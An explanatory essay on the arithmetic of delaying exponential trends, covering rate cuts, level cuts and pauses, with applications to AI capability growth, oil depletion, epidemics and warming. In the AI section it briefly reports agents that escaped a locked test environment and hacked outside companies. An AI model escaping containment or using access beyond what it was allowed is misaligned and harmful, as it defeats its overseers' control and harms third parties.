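# How much time slowing an exponential trend buys before it reaches a threshold

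## Growth rates, doubling times and thresholds

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage every month or every year, so it doubles at equal intervals. Suppose a quantity doubles every four months and has five doublings to go before it reaches a critical level, such as the number of patients that fills a hospital. It will reach that level in twenty months, at 32 times its present size. If it grows a tenth more slowly from today, it will get there a little over two months later, and if it grows half as fast, it will get there twenty months later.

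The growth rate, g, of an exponential trend is its constant proportional rate of increase. A quantity that starts at x₀ grows to x₀ × e^(gt) after time t, where e is about 2.718. The doubling time, d, equals ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. A doubling time of four months therefore means a growth rate of 0.173 per month, or 2.08 per year.

The rule of 70 is a well-known shortcut for the same relation. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year gives the doubling time in years, so consumption that grows 5% a year doubles in about 14 years. Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, wanted every American to learn this rule. It works for growth of a few percent a year but fails badly at the speeds common in AI. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, an increase of 700%, but the rule gives a doubling time of only 1.2 months.

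Percentages cause a similar problem when people talk about growing "half as fast". Halving the yearly increase in the example, from 700% to 350%, means the quantity still grows 4.5-fold a year and needs about 28 months for its five doublings. Halving the monthly increase instead, from 18.9% to 9.5%, raises the time to 38 months, and halving g raises it to 40. It is better to define a slowdown by g, because only g gives an answer that does not depend on the measurement period.

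The critical level is the threshold. How far off it lies is best expressed in remaining doublings, N: the number of times the quantity must still double to get there. A threshold at 32 times the present level is five doublings away, because 2 multiplied by itself five times is 32. Each doubling takes the same time, so

time to threshold = N × d.

In the example, reaching the threshold takes 5 doublings of 4 months each, or 20 months. Cutting the growth rate g by a tenth lengthens each doubling to 4.4 months and the total to 22.2 months, and halving g lengthens them to 8 and 40 months. The delay is the threshold date with the slowdown minus the date without it.

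Some thresholds are physical facts, like the number of beds in a hospital, but in AI people mostly have to choose them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt "common limits". Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, thinks loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

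Nobody knows exactly what level of AI capability is dangerous, but for an exponential trend this matters less than one might expect. If the true threshold is twice as high as people thought, the trend reaches it one doubling time later, which is four months in the example. An error of a factor of ten moves the date by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months.

Exponential growth is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary graph, the example looks harmless for a long time because the quantity is still below a fifth of the threshold after ten of the twenty months. It rises from half the threshold to the threshold in the last four months. On a logarithmic scale, equal heights stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. Since every doubling also takes the same time, the curve becomes a straight line. Algebraically, the logarithm of x₀ × e^(gt) is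 ln x₀ + gt, the equation of a line that starts at ln x₀ and rises with slope g.

### Ways of slowing a trend

People use "slowing down" for at least four different things, and on a logarithmic graph each has its own shape.

A rate cut lowers the growth rate to a fraction s of what it was and keeps it there. The gap between the slowed trend and the original one therefore widens for as long as the cut lasts. Both slowdowns in the example were rate cuts, with s at 0.9 and 0.5.

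A level cut is a one-time reduction of a quantity by a factor k, after which it grows at its old rate. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes something close to this for AI companies. In its example, a company cuts the share of its computing power devoted to making its models more capable from 66% to 20%, and uses more of its chips to serve customers. That is a level cut with k equal to 3.3. If the company keeps buying chips as quickly as before and holds the new share, its computing power for research keeps growing at the old rate from a lower start. "Cutting research computing by half" can therefore mean halving the amount or halving its growth rate, which are different policies.

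A temporary slowdown cuts the growth rate for some months. The rate then returns to its old value, provided that progress held back during the slowdown does not all arrive at once afterwards. A full pause is the extreme case, in which the growth rate falls to zero until the pause ends. Simple formulas give the delay from each of these measures, but the formulas differ, and a measure that looks drastic can delay the threshold less than one that looks mild.

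It also matters which quantity people slow, because reducing the level of one quantity can reduce the growth rate of another. For example, researchers use computing power to discover better algorithms, so a company that permanently gives up two thirds of its research computing power should expect its algorithms to improve more slowly from then on.

### The quantities that grow in AI

The question became practical for AI in 2026. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that AI companies could be close to automating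 AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they wanted the option because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause model training. In September Amodei (2026) called for slower progress now in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he means slowing development without halting it, and he suggests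 that a delay of roughly "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would be worth having. In the example of the five doublings, cutting the growth rate by a tenth gains far less time than that, while halving it gains enough.

Anyone who wants to pace AI development has to decide what to slow, since several quantities grow at once and drive each other.

Compute is the computing power companies use to develop or run AI. Researchers count it either in operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it trains a model, or in chips and the hours they run. Because companies own many kinds of chip, Dean and Larsen would convert them all to a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100.

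Research compute is the compute a company spends on experiments, on AI agents doing research and on training, rather than on serving customers. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that researchers think of ideas and write the code to try them, then use research compute to test which ones work. Outsiders usually cannot see how a company divides its compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists this division as one of three things for the public to track. Deciding what belongs in each category takes some judgment. Dean and Larsen count a project as capabilities work if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer, and they keep a separate category for customer traffic that a company later uses for training.

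Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures it by how much less training compute a newer model needs to match an older one. If a capability took five units of compute last year and takes one unit now, efficiency has risen fivefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds a second method, which holds training compute fixed and tracks how far capability rises. The same paper also gives an example of compute savings, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This gap mainly shows that companies' methods differ at any given moment, since a month is too short to establish a rate of progress over time. Those differences make a single industry-wide figure hard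 to pin down.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A company that trains a model with three times the operations and algorithms twice as efficient has six times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the growth rates of compute and efficiency add.

That product assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), such that the new algorithm run with C/f(C) matches the old one run with C. In experiments summarized by Epoch AI, the researchers compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Some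 of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore result from growing compute. The experiments used far less compute than training a modern model does, so it is uncertain how far the pattern holds at full scale.

The time horizon measures what an AI can do more directly than any of these quantities. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The research organization METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long the task takes a human. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent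 a 50% chance of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures time horizons by how long tasks take humans, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer with no knowledge of the project, and the tasks are tidier than most real work.

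METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted their time horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend. The doubling time was about seven months, though METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that it may have been four months in 2024, the rate used in the example above. Five doublings would take an AI from tasks of one eight-hour day to tasks of 256 hours, which is more than six working weeks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so it cannot currently confirm that a model has reached a threshold of several weeks, which is about four doublings higher.

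## How much delay a lower rate, a lower level or a pause buys

A trend that starts at x₀ and grows at rate g reaches a threshold X at the time T when x₀ × e^(gT) = X. Dividing by x₀ and taking logarithms gives

T = ln(X/x₀) / g.

This equals N × d, because N = ln(X/x₀) / ln 2 and d = ln 2 / g. In the example of five doublings of four months each, T is 20 months.

Lowering the growth rate lengthens the doubling time, d, while lowering the current level increases N, the number of doublings left before the threshold. A pause changes neither, so it delays the threshold by the length of the pause.

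### Lowering the growth rate

A rate cut replaces g with s × g, so the time to the threshold becomes T/s. The delay is the difference:

delay = T/s − T = T(1 − s)/s.

If a trend is 20 months from the threshold, cutting its growth rate by 10% delays the crossing by 2.2 months, a 25% cut delays it by 6.7 months, and a 50% cut delays it by 20 months. The delay grows faster than the cut because the time remaining is divided by the fraction of the growth rate that is left. Deepening the cut from 50% to 60% adds 10 months, and deepening it from 80% to 90% adds 100.

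Rearranged, the formula gives the growth rate needed for a given delay, which is T/(T + delay) of the original rate. Gaining Amodei's "extra year or two" would require cutting the growth rate by 60% to 75% if the threshold is 8 months away, 38% to 55% if it is 20 months away, and 23% to 38% if it is 40 months away.

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, used a rate cut of this kind in an experiment. In their scenario, a country has 974 cases of a disease, and the number doubles every three days. Hand-washing and social distancing would stretch the doubling time to eight days. One million cases is ten doublings away, so the country gets there in 30 days without the measures and 80 days with them, a delay of 50 days. The formula gives the same delay with s = 3/8, since 30 × (5/8)/(3/8) = 50.

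They put the scenario to 459 students at Swiss universities in March 2020 and asked them not to use calculators. Some students estimated how much time the measures would gain before the country reached a million cases. Their median answer was exactly 50 days when the question gave doubling times, and 60 days when it gave daily growth rates. Other students estimated how many cases the measures would avoid in the first 30 days. The right answer is about 985,000, but the median answers were 82,000 with doubling times and 8,600 with growth rates. People seem to judge a slowdown much better as time gained than as a smaller quantity, though 36% of the students who saw the easiest version still underestimated the time gained.

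### Lowering the level, or slowing down for a while

After a level cut by a factor k, the trend needs log₂ k more doublings than before, at its old speed, so

delay = d × log₂ k.

Halving the quantity delays reaching the threshold by one doubling time, or four months in the example, and cutting it to a tenth delays it by 13.3 months. The delay is the same however far off the threshold is, because N does not appear in the formula. Raising the threshold by a factor k has the same effect as dividing the quantity by k, because only the ratio of the two matters. A hospital that doubles its number of beds fills up one doubling time later.

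During a temporary slowdown of length D, the trend advances only as far as it would have in s × D at full speed, so

delay = (1 − s) × D.

A year at half speed delays the crossing by six months. In a pause, s is zero, so the delay is D, the full length of the pause. Both results assume that the slowdown ends before the trend crosses the threshold. If the trend crosses first, the delay is the same as for a permanent rate cut, and extending the slowdown adds no further delay.

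With a doubling time of four months, the delays in months are:

| Measure | Delay | 2 doublings away (8 months) | 5 doublings away (20 months) | 10 doublings away (40 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate cut by 10% | T(1 − s)/s | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Growth rate cut by 25% | T(1 − s)/s | 2.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Growth rate cut by 50% | T(1 − s)/s | 8 | 20 | 40 |
| Level cut to a half | d × log₂ k | 4 | 4 | 4 |
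| Level cut to a tenth | d × log₂ k | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Half speed for 12 months | (1 − s)D | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pause of 6 months | D | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The farther away the threshold is, the more time a lasting rate cut buys compared with a one-off measure such as a pause. When the threshold is two doublings away, a six-month pause buys more than twice as much time as a permanent 25% rate cut. When it is ten doublings away, the rate cut buys more than twice as much time as the pause.

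The company in Dean and Larsen's example gives up 70% of its research compute, so k is 3.3. If that compute doubled every four months, the company would reach any given amount 6.9 months later. Cutting the growth rate by 15% would cause a slightly longer delay if the threshold were ten doublings away. To match the 6.9 months, the growth rate would have to fall by 26% if the threshold were five doublings away, and by 46% if it were two.

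The formulas assume that the trend would otherwise grow at a constant rate and that the threshold stays fixed. They also assume that a lower level does not itself lower the growth rate, and that nobody quickly makes up the lost progress once a slowdown ends. A threshold on a running total, such as all the oil the world has burned, needs a different formula, as does a trend whose growth rate rises with its level.

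A pause delays the threshold by its full length only if it stops the whole trend. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) projects that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The assumption that time horizons grow at a constant rate is questionable, even though their growth looks exponential. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. METR's method treats each doubling of the time a task takes humans as an equal step in difficulty for AIs, whereas the reanalysis estimated the relationship from the data. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range.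 Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, since their method does not use release dates. But a doubling time estimated partly from the easy stretch could be too short for the remaining doublings. If those took five months each instead of four, the threshold in the example would be 25 months away, and every rate cut would buy a quarter more time than it would at four months.

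### Late starts, fast trends and wrong estimates

A rate cut affects only the growth still to come. If it starts after w months, the delay is (T − w)(1 − s)/s. In the example, halving the growth rate today delays the threshold by 20 months, but halving it ten months from now delays it by only 10. After that wait, the growth rate would have to fall by two thirds to gain the full 20 months.

Waiting to cut the growth rate sacrifices less delay when the cut is smaller. Each month of waiting shortens the delay by a month if the rate is halved, by a third of a month if it is cut by 25%, and by about three days if it is cut by 10%. A six-month pause delays the crossing by six months whether it starts today or in month 19, as long as it begins before the trend crosses the threshold, and the timing of a level cut makes no difference either. There may be good reasons to pause early, such as uncertainty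 about where the threshold lies, but these formulas don't account for them.

The same percentage cut in the growth rate also produces a shorter delay when growth is faster, because the delay is proportional to T and therefore to d. METR (2026) put the doubling time of AI time horizons at 196.5 days over its whole series of models and 130.8 days for models released since 2023. With five doublings to go, a 25% rate cut delays the threshold by 10.8 months at the slower pace and 7.2 at the faster one. A government that uses an old doubling time to estimate the delay will therefore overestimate it if growth has sped up since.

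Errors in estimating the doubling time can shift the threshold date as much as a policy would. METR's estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8 when it switched to a new set of tasks. Over five doublings the difference is 5.7 months, slightly more than the delay from a 20% rate cut on the faster trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports fair confidence only that time horizons double one to four times a year. Across that range, five doublings take from 15 months to five years, and a 25% rate cut adds between 5 and 20 months.

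An error in the threshold changes the arrival time less when the trend is faster. METR wrote that if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings, the arrival time of a capability would change by only around two years, based on a doubling time of seven months. In the example, where the trend is faster, the same error changes the arrival time by 13 months.

Such an error also changes how much time a rate cut buys. If the true threshold in the example is ten times as high as people think, it is 8.3 doublings away, and halving the growth rate buys 33 months instead of 20. If it is a tenth as high, only 1.7 doublings remain, and the same cut buys less than 7 months. Level cuts and pauses buy the same time in either case, provided they come before the trend reaches the threshold, so they are more dependable than a rate cut for someone who fears that the threshold is nearer than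 it looks.

### When the growth rate itself declines

Slowing exponential growth delays the date it reaches a threshold but doesn't prevent it from getting there. *On COVID-19 Modelling* points out that each time governments double an epidemic's doubling time, they halve its growth rate, but the growth is still exponential however many times they do this.

Suppose instead that the growth rate in the example keeps halving every twelve months. The quantity goes through three doublings in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 0.75 in the third, and the total approaches six but never reaches it. The quantity therefore crosses a threshold five doublings away in month 32 rather than month 20, and it never crosses one six doublings away, which the original trend would have crossed in month 24.

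In a smoother version, the growth rate declines continuously at a rate q, so that after time t it is g × e^(−qt). Adding up the growth until time t gives

ln(x/x₀) = (g/q)(1 − e^(−qt)).

The trend reaches the threshold when this equals gT, where T is the time it would have needed at a constant rate. Solving for t gives

new time = −(1/q) × ln(1 − qT).

If qT is 1 or more, the logarithm has no value and the trend never reaches the threshold. For a threshold that is five years away at the present growth rate, the results are:

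| q per year | Fall in the growth rate over the first year | Time to the threshold | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 years | none |
| 0.05 | 5% | 5.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 0.10 | 10% | 6.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.15 | 14% | 9.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 0.19 | 17% | 15.8 years | 10.8 years |
| 0.20 | 18% | never | unlimited |

The trend never reaches the threshold if its growth rate halves in less than about 69% of T. That is three and a half years for a threshold five years away, and 14 months for one that is 20 months away. A slow decline therefore delays reaching a near threshold only slightly. With q at 0.1, the 20 months in the example become 22.

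The table also shows how hard it is to forecast with a declining growth rate. If the growth rate falls by 14% in the first year, the trend still reaches the threshold in about nine years, but if it falls by 18%, the trend never gets there. Few real trends are measured precisely enough to distinguish these two cases after a year.

A curve whose growth rate declines in this way is a Gompertz curve, one of the S-shaped curves called sigmoids. A sigmoid starts almost exponential, passes an inflection point after which each month adds less than the month before, and levels off towards a ceiling. The best-known sigmoid is the logistic curve. Its growth rate is proportional to the room left below the ceiling, so it falls as the quantity grows. Its inflection point is at half the ceiling.

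A logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling L reaches a threshold X later than pure exponential growth would, by about d × log₂(1/(1 − X/L)), where d is the doubling time. The delay is one doubling time (four months in the example) if the threshold is at half the ceiling, and about 13 months if it is at 90% of the ceiling. Levelling off gains little time unless the ceiling is close to the threshold or below it.

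### Do all exponentials level off in time?

Many people who doubt that AI will become dangerous soon argue that nothing grows exponentially forever. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay by someone with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, compares AI to bacteria, which grow exponentially until they reach the edge of the petri dish. The essay argues that AI will also reach several limits. Chips are approaching physical limits. Algorithms become harder to improve after the first large gains, as happened with sorting algorithms. Companies have already used much of the text on the internet and in books, and AI can create new knowledge only as fast as someone can test it in the real world. Finally, the world is too unpredictable for even a vastly more intelligent AI to plan far ahead. According to the essay, any one of these limits would be enough to end exponential growth.

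That last point is right, but a constraint only keeps a trend from reaching a threshold if it takes effect in time. The author recognizes this and predicts that the limits will apply once AI reaches roughly the human level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". The essay puts the likely upper limit at a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows. Many of the thresholds that worry people are below that. For example, an AI could do the work of a good AI researcher without surpassing such a person, so the trend could cross that threshold before leveling off where the author expects.

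A commenter on the essay also expects a sigmoid but thinks it will level off far above human ability. The commenter argues that more efficient algorithms must be possible because humans learn from much less data than language models. Human brains also have limits that computers lack, such as neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second and a skull that has to fit through the birth canal. The author replied that evolution may have done much of the brain's learning in advance, which would make humans weaker evidence for efficient algorithms. They disagree about the height of the ceiling, which neither this exchange nor the general rule that exponentials level off can settle.

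In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but objects that forecasters tend to expect the bend right when they are making the forecast. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to flatten out, but they kept falling. Yearly additions of solar power also kept growing, despite repeated official forecasts that they would level off.

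His main example is a study of METR's time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to the 15 models that led the field at release, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the inflection point and had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve's ceiling was probably below five hours.

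AI soon passed that. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* reports a later time horizon of 12 hours. METR's measurements are noisy at that length, but the error would have to be very large for the true time horizon to be only five hours.

Ge and colleagues presented their curve as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential, not a refutation. It fit the existing data more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for the exponential. But they warned that this comparison was unfair, because they had fitted the time horizons directly while METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Direct fitting gives most of the weight to the few newest models, whose values are by far the largest.

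They also proposed another model, which has held up better so far. It treats an AI's time horizon as the product of two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for the reasoning skills that companies began to train into models in 2024. They prove that the product of several sigmoids can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off, if their inflection points come one after another. On this view, exponential progress in AI depends on new breakthroughs arriving as earlier ones run out.

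They estimate that the base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. METR's chart ends in May 2026, with a model near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so it cannot show which forecast was right. The 12-hour result is evidence against the simple logistic curve, but it is little evidence for or against this forecast.

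*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why such fits so often go wrong. Early data contain a lot of information about the growth rate but almost none about the ceiling. For example, suppose a quantity grows at a constant rate until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical before any of them slows, so even perfect measurements could not tell them apart. The paper also simulates two epidemics that differ in how much immunity two groups of people have. The case numbers were the same for 18 days and then diverged widely.

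When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to noisy data from a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. A logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, so estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. The researchers suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound in most cases. METR similarly says it doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings.

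It is easier to check whether the growth rate has already begun to fall. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it. On three of four measures of capability, including METR's time horizons, the best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast. In the formula, this means q had been negative since 2023, and a q of −0.1 would shorten a five-year wait to about four.

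Most of Epoch AI's eight curves allowed only a constant or rising rate, so they could not have shown a slowdown. The pair of trends that fit best could have shown one, but it showed an acceleration instead. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and training works especially well. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to write working machine-learning code and no other tools, showed steady progress with no acceleration. This is good evidence that the growth rate had not begun to fall in these fields by April 2026. The evidence is weaker for work that is harder to check, and it cannot rule out a later decline.

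Alexander thinks the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand what drives it. The airspeed record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, and a good engineer could have worked out that the engines of the time couldn't push a plane any faster. For AI, forecasters can estimate how quickly companies will build data centers, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data.

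For people who distrust all such models, Alexander proposes Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *a* years, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is *a*/(*a* + *t*). Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which made it seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it levels off by itself before the threshold in the example, 20 months away, is 19%.

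These odds depend heavily on the starting date. Lindy's law counts from the last time the trend changed, and results from Epoch AI suggest the trend changed in September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Counting from then, the chance of another change within two years of Alexander's essay rises from 22% to about 55%. That figure covers changes in either direction, and the 2024 change was towards faster growth. Sandberg and colleagues also advise caution with a similar rule proposed by the physicist J. Richard Gott.

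## Slowed exponentials in oil use, epidemics and carbon emissions

An oil field runs dry when the total pumped from it equals the amount it held. The threshold applies to this total, not to the amount pumped in any one year, so slowing the growth of oil use buys less time than the formula for a rate cut suggests.

### Oil and coal

Suppose people use r₀ barrels this year and their use grows at rate g. Between now and time T they use (r₀/g)(e^(gT) − 1) barrels in all. The oil runs out when this equals the remaining stock, R, which happens at

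time to exhaustion = (1/g) × ln(gR/r₀ + 1).

Here R/r₀ is the number of years the stock would last at today's rate of use. Bartlett derived this formula in 1978 and twenty years later apologized for overlooking R. T. Robiscoe, who had published it in the same journal in 1973.

An oil reserve that would last 100 years at today's rate of use lasts 30 years if use grows 7% a year and 43 years if it grows 3.5%. Halving the growth rate therefore adds 13 years, whereas it would add 30 years for a quantity that itself grows exponentially and is 30 years from its threshold. Even stopping growth would add only 70 years, because people would still use oil at today's rate.

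To illustrate the problem, Bartlett imagines bacteria that double in number every minute. They start as a single cell in a bottle at 11:00 and fill it at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is 3% full. Finding three more empty bottles at 11:59 quadruples the space, but all four are full by 12:02.

He calls this mathematically identical to the growing use of fossil fuels. That is true while growth is steady, but a slowdown affects the two differently. If the bacteria start dividing half as often at 11:58, when the bottle is a quarter full, it fills at 12:02 instead of noon, so the remaining time doubles. An oil field that is a quarter used up, and whose output has always doubled every ten years, has 20 years left. Halving the growth rate extends that to only about 26 years, not 40, because the wells keep pumping at today's pace and only the later increases shrink, whereas slower division immediately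 halves the number of bacteria added each minute.

Bartlett applied the formula to the world's oil, starting from production of 16.7 billion barrels in 1970. He took three estimates of how much remained and calculated how many years each would last at different rates of yearly growth in production:

| Oil remaining | 0% growth | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil only (1,691 billion barrels) | 101 | 69.9 | 55.3 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 29.8 | 24.1 |
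| With known oil shale (1,881 billion) | 113 | 75.4 | 59.0 | 49.2 | 37.8 | 31.2 | 25.1 |
| With four times as much shale (2,451 billion) | 147 | 90.3 | 68.5 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 34.6 | 27.5 |

Crude oil production grew about 7% a year from 1890 to 1970. Halving the growth rate from 10% to 5% makes the oil last about 50% longer, but halving it from 2% to 1% adds only 25%. The largest estimate of the oil supply is 45% higher than the smallest. The extra oil would last 46 years if production stayed level, but less than five years if production grew 7% a year. Bartlett calculated that even if the whole Earth were made of oil, it would last only 342 years at the historical growth rate.

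Bartlett concluded that you can reliably predict how long a resource will last under exponential growth without an accurate estimate of its size. The table supports this for fast growth, but the prediction also requires a constant growth rate, which is the weaker assumption. Bartlett assumed that use grows steadily until the last barrel and then drops to zero. But oil production in the United States peaked in 1970, when about half of the oil in the lower 48 states was still in the ground.

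Growth in American coal production had slowed much earlier. Production grew 6.7% a year from the 1860s until about 1910, then stayed roughly level for sixty years. Bartlett calculated that if the growth had continued, the country would have used up the low estimate of its coal by about 1967 and the high estimate by about 1990. Instead, in 1972 it still had enough for 680 to 2,872 years at that year's output. However, coal use leveled off because much of the growth in energy demand was met by oil and natural gas, which could also run out.

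A report to Congress said that coal reserves would last more than 500 years "at current levels of output", but the government was planning to raise output. At the 5% annual growth that the Carter administration wanted, the coal would last 71 to 99 years. At the Ford administration's 10%, it would last 42 to 57 years.

A stock can last forever only if its use shrinks. If there is enough for 100 years at today's use, and use falls by 1% a year, all future use adds up to exactly the remaining stock, which never quite runs out. Bartlett proposed managing resources this way in a 1986 paper and called it "sustained availability". The same arithmetic applies to an exponential trend whose growth rate keeps declining.

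### Travel restrictions and lower transmission

An epidemic sends out infected travelers roughly in proportion to its size. If border controls stop a share c of them, the epidemic has to become 1/(1 − c) times as large before it sends the same number abroad. Outbreaks in other countries therefore start later by

delay = ln(1/(1 − c)) / g.

Stopping infected travelers is a level cut. If cases double every three days, stopping half of the infected travelers delays the epidemic by three days, stopping 90% by ten days and stopping 99% by about 20. Each further tenfold reduction adds another ten days.

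The delay is shorter for faster diseases. Cases of SARS doubled about every 5.8 days in 2003, while cases of a pandemic flu might double in as little as 2.3 days. Stopping 80% of infected travelers would delay the spread of SARS by 13 days but that of the flu by only five. Even stopping 99% would delay the flu by just over two weeks, which is little help when producing enough vaccine takes months. Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues (*Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic*, 2006) also found in simulations that border restrictions were unlikely to have much effect, but that a combination of measures could reduce transmission and save many lives.

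Unlike a one-time cut, a travel restriction has to stay in place. If a country lifts a 99% block before its own outbreak has started, arrivals of infected people rise a hundredfold, and most of the remaining delay disappears.

A travel block can prevent an outbreak instead of delaying it if the country where the disease started gets it under control early. When there are only a few hundred cases, the infected travelers stopped at the border may be the only ones who would ever have come. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the original epidemic keeps growing.

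SARS shows the importance of controlling an outbreak at its source. Air travel fell sharply during the epidemic, but infected people kept arriving in new countries. SARS could be stopped mainly because patients became most infectious well after symptoms appeared, so hospitals could isolate them in time. People with flu can infect others before they feel ill, which makes isolation and airport screening less effective.

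Isolating patients, washing hands and keeping a distance lower an epidemic's growth rate by reducing transmission. In *On COVID-19 Modelling*, the growth rate is β − γ, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and γ is the rate at which infected people stop being infectious. Cutting transmission by a given percentage therefore lowers the growth rate by a larger percentage. If β is twice γ, cutting transmission by a quarter halves the growth rate, and cutting it by half stops the epidemic from growing.

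In Schonger and Sele's scenario, measures that lengthened the doubling time from three days to eight delayed the country from reaching a million cases by 50 days. Border controls would have to stop all but about one in 100,000 infected travelers to achieve the same delay. That comparison depends on the threshold being ten doublings away. Slowing transmission gains five days for each remaining doubling, so a 99% travel block gains more time if fewer than four doublings remain.

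### Delaying two degrees of warming

Carbon emissions combine a running total with a slow response. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined whether limits on fossil fuels could postpone climate change. The EPA's *Can We Delay a Greenhouse Warming?* expected the Earth to warm by 2°C by the middle of the next century and by 5°C by 2100. Einhorn and Charo, in *Carbon Dioxide and the Greenhouse Effect* (1986), list how long the study thought various measures would delay the first 2°C:

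| Measure | Delay in reaching 2°C |
|---|---|
| Taxes from 29% on natural gas to 52% on coal and 100% on shale oil | None measurable |
| Taxes twice as high in every country | 5 years |
| Ban on shale oil | None significant |
| Ban on shale oil and synthetic fuels | 5 years |
| Ban on coal, phased in over 20 years | 15 years |
| Ban on coal and shale oil | Up to 25 years |

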